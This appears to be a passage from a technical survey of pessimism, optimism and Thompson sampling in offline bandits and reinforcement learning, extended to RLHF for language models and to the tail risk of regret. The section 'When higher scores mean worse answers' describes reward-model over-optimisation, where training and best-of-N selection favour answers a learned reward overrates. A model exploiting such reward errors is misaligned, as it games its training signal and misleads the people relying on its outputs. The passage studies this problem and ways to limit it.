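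The same mistake would do little harm online, where the player keeps gathering data. A player going by raw averages would try the lucky arms one after another but drop most of them at the first failure, since one success in two plays is an average of only 0.5. Trying all 30 would lose about 20 successes in total. But a hospital that chose one of these arms from the record and used it on 10,000 patients would lose 4,000 successes.

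The posterior mean also picks the good arm, though only by 0.70 to 0.67. A uniform prior acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which pulls the estimates for arms with few plays towards 0.5 and so has some of the same effect as pessimism. But if the record had just two plays of each bad arm, about nine of them would have succeeded both times. Their posterior mean would be 0.75, so the greedy player would choose one of them, while their lower bound would still be only 0.36. A better prior would also prevent the mistake. Under Beta(3, 7), which expects a success rate of 0.3, two successes out of two would raise the mean to only 0.42.

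### The pessimist's guarantee

Let $r(a)$ be the true average reward of arm $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the record, and $b(a)$ a margin of error. Suppose that every arm's true average lies within its margin. The pessimist picks the arm $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound, $L(a)=\hat r(a)-b(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best arm, then

$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\; r(a^*)-L(\hat a)\;\le\; r(a^*)-L(a^*)\;\le\; 2b(a^*).$$

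The first step holds because the chosen arm's true average is at least its lower bound, and the second because no other arm has a higher lower bound. The last holds because the best arm's true average is at most $\hat r(a^*)+b(a^*)$. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call the inequality folklore.

The pessimist's loss is therefore limited by the uncertainty about the best arm, however little data the record contains on the others. Similar steps bound the loss by $b(a^*)+b(\hat a)$ for the greedy player and $2b(\hat a)$ for the optimist. Both bounds include the margin of the chosen arm, which may be very wide. An online optimist can accept a wide margin because playing the arm narrows it, but with a fixed record it cannot narrow.

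*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, by Rashidinejad and colleagues, uses the margin

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n_a}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms, $n_a$ the number of plays of arm $a$, and $\delta$ the allowed probability that any margin fails. With $\delta=0.05$, the well-tested arm's margin is 0.064, so the pessimist loses at most 0.13. The other arms have margins of about 2, so the bounds for the greedy player and the optimist are useless.

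The same argument works with any other arm in place of $a^*$. If the record contains very little data on the best arm, the pessimist still does nearly as well as the best of the arms with a lot of data.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace the problem to an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Suppose a player picks the option $\hat x$ with the highest estimate $\hat f(x)$, when the truly best option is $x^*$ and the true values are $f(x)$. Then

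$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\le\inf_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big).$$

The first term is small as long as at least one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low. The last term is small only if no option's estimate is much too high. In the 101-arm record, the raw averages for about 70 bad arms are 0.3 too low, which does no harm. The averages for the other 30 or so are 0.7 too high, and one such arm would have been enough to mislead the player. The theorem applies to any choice based on an imperfect score, including a language model's learned reward.

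Buckman and colleagues subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of the uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. In their bound, this multiplies the largest uncertainty over all policies by $1-\alpha$, so full pessimism ($\alpha=1$) removes that term. But the subtraction also multiplies the uncertainty about a good policy by $1+\alpha$, so the best $\alpha$ is generally between 0 and 1.

Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks, good policies are scarce, bad ones are plentiful, and most have too little data to evaluate well. Ordinary estimates, which would be safe if the data were informative about every policy, will then probably make some bad policy look excellent. This argument is about typical problems and is not a theorem, but it fits the widespread overestimation in deep reinforcement learning, which usually goes with poor performance.

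Many practical methods penalise choices that differ from those in the record, whether or not their outcomes are uncertain. This can be too cautious. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to only 1 per cent of 100,000 patients. A thousand results are enough to evaluate it, but these methods still penalise it because doctors rarely chose it. Buckman and colleagues show that such methods may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

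### What the record has to cover

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number $C^*$. For a bandit, $C^*$ is at least $1/\mu(a^*)$, where $\mu(a^*)$ is the probability that a play in the record is of the best arm. A record of $N$ plays therefore contains at least about $N/C^*$ plays of that arm, and the pessimist's expected loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the 101-arm record, $C^*$ is 1.1. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that even with coverage this good, choosing the arm with the highest raw average can give an expected loss of nearly 0.3, however long the record is.

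When $C^*$ is 2 or more, no rule has a better worst case than the pessimist's, up to logarithmic factors. When it is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half the record, and a player who knows this can ignore the rewards and choose the most-played arm. With $C^*=1.5$ and 200 plays, the probability that this is the wrong arm is at most about 1 in 130,000. That probability falls exponentially as the number of plays $N$ grows, while the bound on the pessimist's loss shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$. With a very large penalty, the pessimist would also choose the most-played arm, but it would then do badly when the best arm is in the minority. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases.

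The most-played rule loses its advantage when the right choice depends on the situation, such as a patient's condition. Doctors who nearly always choose well may still usually choose badly for one rare condition. With at least two conditions, the lower-bound rule, applied to each separately, is minimax optimal for every $C^*$, up to logarithms. For $S$ conditions, its loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N}.$$

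If the doctors always chose the best treatment, $C^*=1$ and the loss falls like $1/N$. The pessimistic rule achieves this faster rate without requiring information about how good the doctors were.

### Planning from a record

The difference between covering every policy and covering only the best one is greatest when decisions have delayed consequences. Suppose a plan consists of 20 choices between left and right, and every sequence leads somewhere different. There are 1,048,576 possible paths, so a dataset covering all of them would need at least that many episodes. A pessimistic rule only needs enough data on the best path.

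Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turned this into an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It works like UCBVI, but where UCBVI adds a bonus to an action's estimated value, the pessimist subtracts an uncertainty term, $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and keeps the result between zero and the number of steps left. If $\Gamma_h$ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, the loss is at most

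$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the expectation follows the best policy $\pi^*$ through the true MDP. This is the bandit inequality added up along the best policy's path.

Without the penalty, spurious correlation, as Jin and colleagues call it, is a further source of loss. The planner chooses its policy using the same record that produced the errors in its estimates, so the policy tends to favour states whose estimates are too high by chance. If the planner chose the policy independently of the record, unbiased errors would average out. The penalty makes this part of the loss zero or negative.

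A planner can find the best policy even if no one in the record followed it from start to finish. Suppose all the drivers pass through the same town. Half take the fast road before it and the slow road after it, and the other half do the reverse. The record covers both fast roads, so the planner can join them into a faster route than any driver took.

Jin and colleagues also proved that some loss is unavoidable. They studied linear MDPs, in which $d$ known features of the state and action determine rewards and transitions. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a record for which the expected loss is at least a constant times

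$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}\right],$$

where $\phi$ lists the features at step $h$ and $\Lambda_h$ adds up the information about them in the record. In an MDP with a short list of separate states, the square root is about $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. The upper bound has the same form, multiplied by a factor of order $dH$. That leaves a wide gap: with 10 features and 20 steps, the factor is 200 before constants and logarithms. For MDPs with separate states, Rashidinejad and colleagues also left a gap between their bounds, but according to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, later work settled the minimax rate.

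### Records that favour optimism

Pessimism does badly if the 101-arm example is reversed, so that the arm with 1,000 plays has a true success rate of 0.3 and the 100 arms with one play each have a rate of 0.7. The pessimist chooses the well-tested bad arm because its lower bound is 0.27, while an arm that succeeded on its only play has a lower bound of 0.20. The greedy player and the optimist choose a good arm, and a player using one posterior draw almost certainly does too. The pessimist's guarantee still holds, but the best arm's margin is so wide that the guarantee is useless.

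Xiao and colleagues show that such records undermine the usual claim that pessimism is optimal. They score each arm by

$$\hat r(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

which is pessimistic when $\alpha$ is negative, greedy when it is zero and optimistic when it is positive. If any arm might be the best, the worst-case loss of every algorithm is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of plays of the least-played arm. For $\alpha$ anywhere between $-\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)}$, with a suitable $\delta$, the rule matches this up to logarithms. Greed, optimism and pessimism are therefore all minimax optimal.

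This is compatible with the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who consider only cases in which the record covers the best arm. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of plays of each arm and let any arm be the best, even one played only once. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on whether the people who made the record tended to choose well, or at least tried the best arm often enough.

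The Lai–Robbins bound separates rules online by comparing them in each world. This approach fails offline, where Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best minimax-optimal rule for each world. Suppose two arms have 100 plays each, rewards have variance 1, and the true means differ by 0.4. A player who chooses the arm with the higher average is wrong 0.23 per cent of the time. A player who chooses arm 1 unless arm 2's average is ahead by more than 0.2 is wrong 0.001 per cent of the time if arm 1 is better, but 7.9 per cent of the time if arm 2 is. A player with the same bias towards arm 2 has these error rates reversed, and no single rule can match each biased player in the world that suits it. The ratios between the players' error rates grow without limit as the number of plays increases.

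Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, nevertheless prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds for individual MDPs. Their lower bound limits how well an algorithm can do on both a given problem and a similar one that is hard to distinguish from it, so an algorithm can't beat the bound through a bias that happens to suit only one of them. They also assume that the record covers the best policy. Their penalty depends on how much the reward and the value of the next state vary, so it is smaller where outcomes are predictable. If moves and rewards are deterministic and the record covers every reachable state and action, the loss falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

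Xiao and colleagues also identify a narrower sense in which pessimism is better. They measure a problem's difficulty by the expected error of a good estimate of the best arm's average reward, made by a statistician who is told which arm is best. The pessimistic rule's loss never exceeds this difficulty by more than a logarithmic factor, while the losses of the greedy and optimistic rules can be far larger. Under this standard, large losses are acceptable when the data contain little information about the best arm. That is reasonable if no rule could be expected to do well in such cases, but the other rules did well in the reversed example.

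When ten arms have different success rates, and a random five have very long records while the others have one play each, Xiao and colleagues' loss bound is smaller for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6 per cent. With two arms and one long record, that probability is guaranteed to be at least 50 per cent. These figures compare upper bounds, but simulations of actual losses also favoured pessimism in a growing share of problems as the number of arms increased.

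*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares pessimistic rules that use differently shaped sets of plausible parameters. Limiting the error in each direction separately gives a guarantee at least as good, up to logarithmic factors, as limiting the total squared error. When only one of 100 directions matters for the best policy, the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of it is ten times smaller.

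### Posterior sampling from a fixed record

If a player's prior is correct, an arm's expected reward is its posterior mean. With no later rounds to prepare for, the best choice is therefore the greedy one, the arm with the highest posterior mean. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves this for choices that depend on the situation, and notes that the greedy policy therefore does at least as well on average as the pessimistic one. For the same reason, it does at least as well on average as acting on a posterior draw.

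In the original 101-arm example, a player who believed the uniform priors would expect a success rate of 0.70 from the well-tested arm and about 0.65 from the arm chosen by one posterior draw. The true success rate of posterior sampling is about 0.30, because the uniform priors are wrong about the other 100 arms.

One draw does have a guarantee on average over the prior. The argument that explained Thompson sampling's success online compared the upper bounds of the drawn arm $A$ and the best arm $A^*$. It works just as well with lower bounds. The two arms have the same distribution given the record, so the expected loss is

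$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{A^*}-L(A^*)]+\mathbb{E}[L(A)-\theta_A].$$

If the lower bounds are reliable, the second term is at most slightly positive, so the average uncertainty about the best arm limits the loss, much as it does for the pessimist. But this average is taken over the player's beliefs. With uniform priors, the player is almost certain that one of the 100 barely tested arms is the best, so this limit on the loss is large.

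A player can also take many posterior draws for each arm instead of acting on a single one. Their average gives the posterior mean, and a low percentile gives a lower bound. In Jin and colleagues' linear MDPs, the pessimist's penalty is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation under a normal prior. The greedy Bayesian and the pessimist therefore differ in how far they trust the prior, as in the earlier argument for considering several priors at once.

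### Goals other than average reward

A pessimist who wants a high worst-case reward may choose differently from one who wants to limit regret. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* illustrates the difference with two arms. Suppose the data put one arm's success rate between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other's between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower-bound rule picks the first arm. But the first arm could be 0.4 worse than the second, and the second could be 0.4 worse than the first. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 0.2 in either case. Randomising can therefore help limit regret even when the player can't learn anything more.

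Some decision-makers care mainly about bad outcomes. A doctor may prefer a treatment that works slightly less well on average but rarely does serious harm. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy and choose the policy with the best lower bound on a measure of risk, such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average reward over a specified worst fraction of outcomes.

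Wan and colleagues prove that the loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$, the minimax rate, as long as the record covers the best policy. The rate is the same as for average reward, but the constants can be larger. Their error bound for the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 20 times the bound for the ordinary average. They also assume that the player knows how likely each recorded choice was, which is realistic for a website that randomises its own recommendations but often not for hospital records.

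The method can also compare policies that the record covers only in part. Suppose a policy's choices appear in the record for 95 per cent of patients, but nobody tried its choice for the other 5 per cent. An earlier pessimistic method for average reward gives such a policy a value of minus infinity. Wan and colleagues instead assume the worst possible outcome for the 5 per cent and use the data on everyone else, so the policy can still be chosen if its results for the other patients are good enough.

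## How are the three rules used when language models learn from human preferences?

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers have only a fixed record of judgements, while others can keep collecting more. In both cases, each prompt is like a bandit problem with an enormous number of arms, one for every possible answer.

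### From comparisons to a trained model

People usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, by assuming that

$$\Pr(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another is preferred 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is preferred 95 per cent of the time.

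Next, the developer trains the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's distribution over answers and $\pi$ the new one, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, and that answer scores 1 point more than all the others. With $\beta=1$, the trained model should give it 2.7 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it should give it 99.6 per cent of the time.

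Thompson sampling and optimism help the developer decide which answers people should compare, and pessimism helps the developer decide how far to trust the scores.

### Choosing comparisons by Thompson sampling

The usual practice is to draw two answers from the language model at random, which researchers call passive exploration. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether a better choice of answers could save human effort. They represented uncertainty with an ensemble of ten small neural networks, each of which scored answers using the language model's internal representation of them. For every prompt, the language model wrote 100 answers, and one of these rules picked two for comparison:

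- Passive exploration picks two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high scores from a single reward model and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes its top-scoring answer, then draws again for the second answer, repeating until the two differ.

Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 comparisons, it matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it uses comparisons on answers whose quality is uncertain even when they are clearly not the best.

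For one prompt, the raters preferred one answer to another 57.5 per cent of the time. Boltzmann exploration ended up rating the less preferred answer higher. Double Thompson sampling also did so at times, but its estimates were uncertain enough that the other answer could still be better, and further comparisons corrected the mistake.

The raters in this study were simulated, using a reward model built on a much larger language model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of simulated raters in a larger study, which trained a language model with nine billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its method matched a conventional one that used 200,000 comparisons, all between answers from the starting model.

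One method uses infomax rather than Thompson sampling, with an ensemble of 100 networks and 16 answers per prompt. One example prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would give the developer almost no information, so infomax picks "positive" and "Neutral." for comparison instead.

Part of the saving came from updating both models after every 64 comparisons. A version that updated this often but compared random pairs also did much better than the conventional method. In earlier attempts to update this often, performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

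Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling, so their study doesn't overturn the earlier ranking. Infomax's earlier weakness may matter less here, because the language model improves during training and fewer of its 16 answers are clearly bad. They also project that their method with a million comparisons would match the conventional method with a billion. That projection extends the conventional method's curve to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they used, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold saving.

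### Optimism without confidence bounds

Passive exploration can fail completely when the starting model rarely gives the best answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the better one has a reward 1 point higher but a starting probability of 1 in 22,000. With $\beta=0.05$, the ideal model would give the better answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time. But that answer appears in only about one in 11,000 random comparisons, and until it does, the developer is comparing the other answer with itself.

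*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. For small $\beta$, there is a problem with two possible answers in which passive exploration has a substantial chance of staying well short of the best policy for at least $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 when $\beta=0.01$.

An optimist would try the rare answer, but computing an upper confidence bound for every answer a language model could write is impractical. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, avoids this by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that if $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward $r$, then

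$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+V,$$

where $V$ is the highest penalised value anyone could achieve with that reward. The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer, up to the constant $V$.

XPO adds one term to the training objective to lower the probability of answers drawn from the starting model. If those answers become less probable while their reward stays the same, the formula gives a higher $V$. Informally, typical answers should become rare only if something better exists. The term therefore favours the most promising rewards that still fit the comparisons, which is optimism. In the two-answer example, it moves probability directly to the untried answer.

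Xie and colleagues proved that XPO's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, without the factor that is exponential in $1/\beta$. The bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because comparing two answers with very different rewards gives little information about the size of the difference. The proof also assumes that the computer can find the best solution to a training problem that gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

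Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the same method from the reward model's side. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward $r$ that minimises

$$\text{misfit to the comparisons}\;-\;\alpha V(r),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would raise $V$ without changing the fit. VPO prevents this by fixing the average reward of some reference set of answers at zero. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt T$, but with a factor of $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward model's parameters. For $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 163,000, so this bound doesn't rule out the slow learning that XPO provably avoids.

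The measured gains from optimism are small. After three rounds of training on a model with eight billion parameters, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers, against 27.3 for the same procedure without optimism. It scored 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard, another chat test. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 or 4 points. VPO's best AlpacaEval score in a similar comparison was 22.5, against 22.2 for DPO. These tests show that optimism is practical for language models, but they do not show that it reliably improves them.

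### When higher scores mean worse answers

However the developer chooses the comparisons, the fitted reward will contain errors, and training a language model to maximise it will tend to produce responses that it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, fitting other reward models to its judgements and optimising against those. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declines. During the decline, called over-optimisation, a higher fitted score goes with a lower gold reward.

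The same thing happens without further training in best-of-$N$ sampling, where the language model writes $N$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers to some question are correct. The reward model gives correct answers a score of 1 and wrong answers 0, except for one answer in 10,000, which is wrong but gets 1.5.

| Answers sampled | Probability that the chosen answer is correct |
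|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

At first, drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct. Later, it mainly makes it more likely that the samples include an overrated answer, and a single one is enough to be selected. The player who trusted raw averages in the 101-arm record made the same mistake, but here extra computation makes it worse.

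Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the damage with a pessimistic rule for choosing among sampled answers. They assume only that the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers is $\varepsilon^2$. A policy $\pi$ that makes some answers more frequent also makes their errors more frequent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error is at most

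$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

They therefore penalise $C_\pi$, which plays the role of the pessimist's margin of error. The best distribution is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of this penalty and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

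To sample from it, the computer goes through the answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, and returns the first it accepts. In the example, with $\beta=0.05$, it accepts every overrated answer, two thirds of the correct ones and none of the other wrong ones. Correct answers are 500 times as common as overrated ones, so the first accepted answer is correct 99.7 per cent of the time. Having more answers available only reduces the chance that the computer runs out before accepting one.

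The usual KL penalty gives less protection because it multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score. In this example, the KL-penalised policy is correct at most about 93 per cent of the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. Best-of-$N$ with about 100 samples does almost as well as the pessimistic rule, but the right $N$ depends on how rare the overrated answers are, which nobody knows in advance and may vary between prompts.

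Huang and colleagues proved that the pessimistic rule's loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ compared with any policy whose $C_\pi$ is $C$, and that no method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. Under the same assumptions, best-of-$N$ can have a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best choice of $N$. Ignoring constants, this is ten times the pessimistic rule's bound when $\varepsilon=0.001$. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule rose and levelled off.

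The best value of $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, so the developer still has to tune it, though the results of a poor choice don't get steadily worse with more samples. The rule also treats every departure from the starting model as risky, even towards answers whose quality is well established. Buckman and colleagues made the same criticism of many methods for learning from fixed records. An ensemble could in principle distinguish well-established answers from overrated ones, but only if its networks gave conflicting scores to the overrated ones.

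VPO applies pessimism during training when the set of comparisons is fixed. Cen and colleagues do this by reversing the sign of the extra term, so that even the best policy would do less well under the fitted reward. They tested this version with three language models on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy under DPO dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while accuracy under VPO held steady.

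### How the penalty changes the theory

The KL penalty also changes how fast regret grows. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) study a learner who aims for a spread of good answers, given by the distribution $\pi^*$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the true reward. The regret of any policy $\pi$ is the amount by which its penalised value falls below that of $\pi^*$, and it equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$.

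Suppose two answers are equally probable at the start and almost equally good, and the learner's estimate of the difference between them is wrong by $w$. Without a penalty, the learner always gives the answer that looks better, and can lose up to about $w$. With a penalty, the error only shifts the probabilities a little, and the loss is about $w^2/(8\beta)$. Errors shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt t$, so the losses add up to order $\sqrt T$ without the penalty and $\ln T$ with it.

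On the sphere of arms discussed earlier, the loss was also proportional to the square of the error, but regret still grew like $\sqrt T$ because the player had to depart from the arm that looked best in order to learn. Here the ideal policy itself varies its answers, so the learner gets varied data without departing from the policy that looks best.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh analyse an optimistic rule, which puts upper confidence bounds in place of $r$ in the formula for $\pi^*$, and a Thompson-style rule, which uses one reward function drawn from the posterior. In both cases the learner then samples an answer from the resulting distribution. Up to logarithmic factors, both have regret of at most

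$$\min\left\{\sqrt{DT},\ \frac{D}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $D$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions and is about $K$ for $K$ unrelated arms. For any fixed $\beta$, the second term eventually becomes the smaller one, so regret is logarithmic in $T$. Unlike the Lai–Robbins rate, it doesn't depend on the gap between the best arms. The guarantee for the Thompson-style rule is Bayesian, while the optimist's holds in any fixed world.

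*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proved a logarithmic regret bound for an optimistic rule. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proved one for a rule that learns from comparisons and adds no bonus for uncertainty. "Greedy" here means using the estimated rewards in the formula for $\pi^*$, not always giving the top-scoring answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula never reduces an answer's probability below $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its starting value, so any answer that starts with some chance of appearing keeps some chance. A later analysis, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), assumes that every answer starts with some chance.

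An answer keeps at least 37 per cent of its starting probability when the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, but might keep only two billionths when $\beta$ is 0.05. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's bound for greedy rules accordingly contains an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which the optimistic and Thompson-style rules avoid. Greedy sampling is enough only when the penalty is strong enough to keep answers likely to be sampled. This fits Xie and colleagues' example, where passive exploration took exponentially long under a weak penalty.

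None of this makes it easier to find the single best answer. Suppose two answers are equally probable at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the ideal penalised policy gives the better one only 73 per cent of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but over 10,000 rounds it earns about 2,700 less reward than a policy that always gives the better answer.

Making $\beta$ smaller reduces that loss but weakens the logarithmic bound. With $\beta=0.01$ and $D$ of order $\ln T$, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 117,000 rounds, ignoring constants. For unrelated arms, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on regret under a weak penalty, of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ up to logarithmic factors. As $\beta$ approaches zero, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's rules become ordinary UCB and Thompson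 sampling, and the greedy rule becomes ordinary greedy choice, whose regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

Their theorems also assume that the learner sees a noisy reward for each answer instead of a comparison, and that it can sample exactly from the required distribution. They haven't yet tested the rules in experiments.

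## How badly can each rule do through bad luck or wrong beliefs?

Nearly all the regret bounds so far are averages, and an average can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose a hospital tests two treatments on 10,000 patients, and one treatment cures 90 per cent of the patients who get it while the other cures 80 per cent. Under a good rule, the hospital might lose 20 cures on average. That could mean losing about 20 in every trial, or losing 1,000 in one trial out of 50 and none in the rest.

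### The tail of the regret distribution

To tell these cases apart, we need the regret of a single run,

$$R(T)=\sum_a N_a(T)\,(\theta^*-\theta_a),$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the player pulled arm $a$ in that run. The tail of the regret distribution is the probability that $R(T)$ exceeds $x$, for large values of $x$.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied this tail for rules that reach the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. Ordinary runs of these rules are quite predictable. With normal rewards of variance 1, a gap of 0.1 between two arms and a million rounds, the long-run formulas give a regret of about 276, with a standard deviation of 105. If regret were normally distributed, a loss of 50,000 would be more than 470 standard deviations above the mean and would never happen in practice. Fan and Glynn proved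 that for normal rewards, and for most other continuous ones,

$$\Pr(R(T)>x)\approx\frac1x$$

for $x$ between any small power of $T$ and a fraction of $T$. This suggests a probability on the order of 1 in 50,000. (The approximation describes only the power of $x$, so the true figure could be many times higher or lower.)

The tail of the regret distribution is nearly as heavy as it can be. If average regret is of order $\ln T$, the probability of losing an amount proportional to $T$ can be at most of order $\ln T/T$, because otherwise those losses alone would push the average too high. Average squared regret grows roughly in proportion to $T$ or faster, even though average regret grows only like $\ln T$.

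### An unlucky start

Very large losses usually begin with bad luck on the best arm. Take two arms that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.8, and suppose the better one fails on its first $n$ tries. KL-UCB then gives it a score of $1-t^{-1/n}$ in round $t$. The worse arm's score settles near 0.8, so the player returns to the better arm only around round $5^n$, or somewhat later because the worse arm has a small bonus too. After five failures that is round 3,125, and after six it is round 15,625. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a player who starts with six failures on the better arm, which has a probability of one in a million, therefore never returns to it and gets about 1,000 fewer successes.

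Each extra failure divides the probability by ten but multiplies the wait by five. The probability of losing more than $x$ rounds in this way is therefore roughly $x^{-1.43}$, since $\ln 10/\ln 5=1.43$. Thompson sampling has the same exponent because, as shown earlier, each extra failure also multiplies its average wait by five.

The same reasoning gives the general formula for two arms. Suppose the best arm's first $n$ results look like those of an arm with mean $z$, below the worse arm's mean $\theta_2$. The probability of this is about $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(z,\theta^*)}$, and it keeps the player away until about round $e^{n\,\mathrm{KL}(z,\theta_2)}$. The probability of losing $x$ rounds is then about $x^{-\kappa}$, where

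$$\kappa=\inf_{z<\theta_2}\frac{\mathrm{KL}(z,\theta^*)}{\mathrm{KL}(z,\theta_2)}.$$

For arms that succeed or fail, the worst possible start is all failures, $z=0$, which gives the 1.43 above. With normal rewards, the first results can be arbitrarily low. The lower they are, the less it matters whether the true mean is $\theta^*$ or $\theta_2$, so $\kappa$ is 1. For success-or-failure arms, $\kappa$ also approaches 1 as their success probabilities get closer, and it is 1.03 when they are 0.81 and 0.80.

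Good luck on the worse arm is a much less likely cause of very large regret. The probability that the 80 per cent arm averages 90 per cent over 10,000 plays is about $e^{-367}$. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with very large regret, the player's estimate of the worse arm is almost always accurate. Their simulations of KL-UCB on success-or-failure arms matched the predicted exponents over horizons of only 3,400 to 10,000 rounds.

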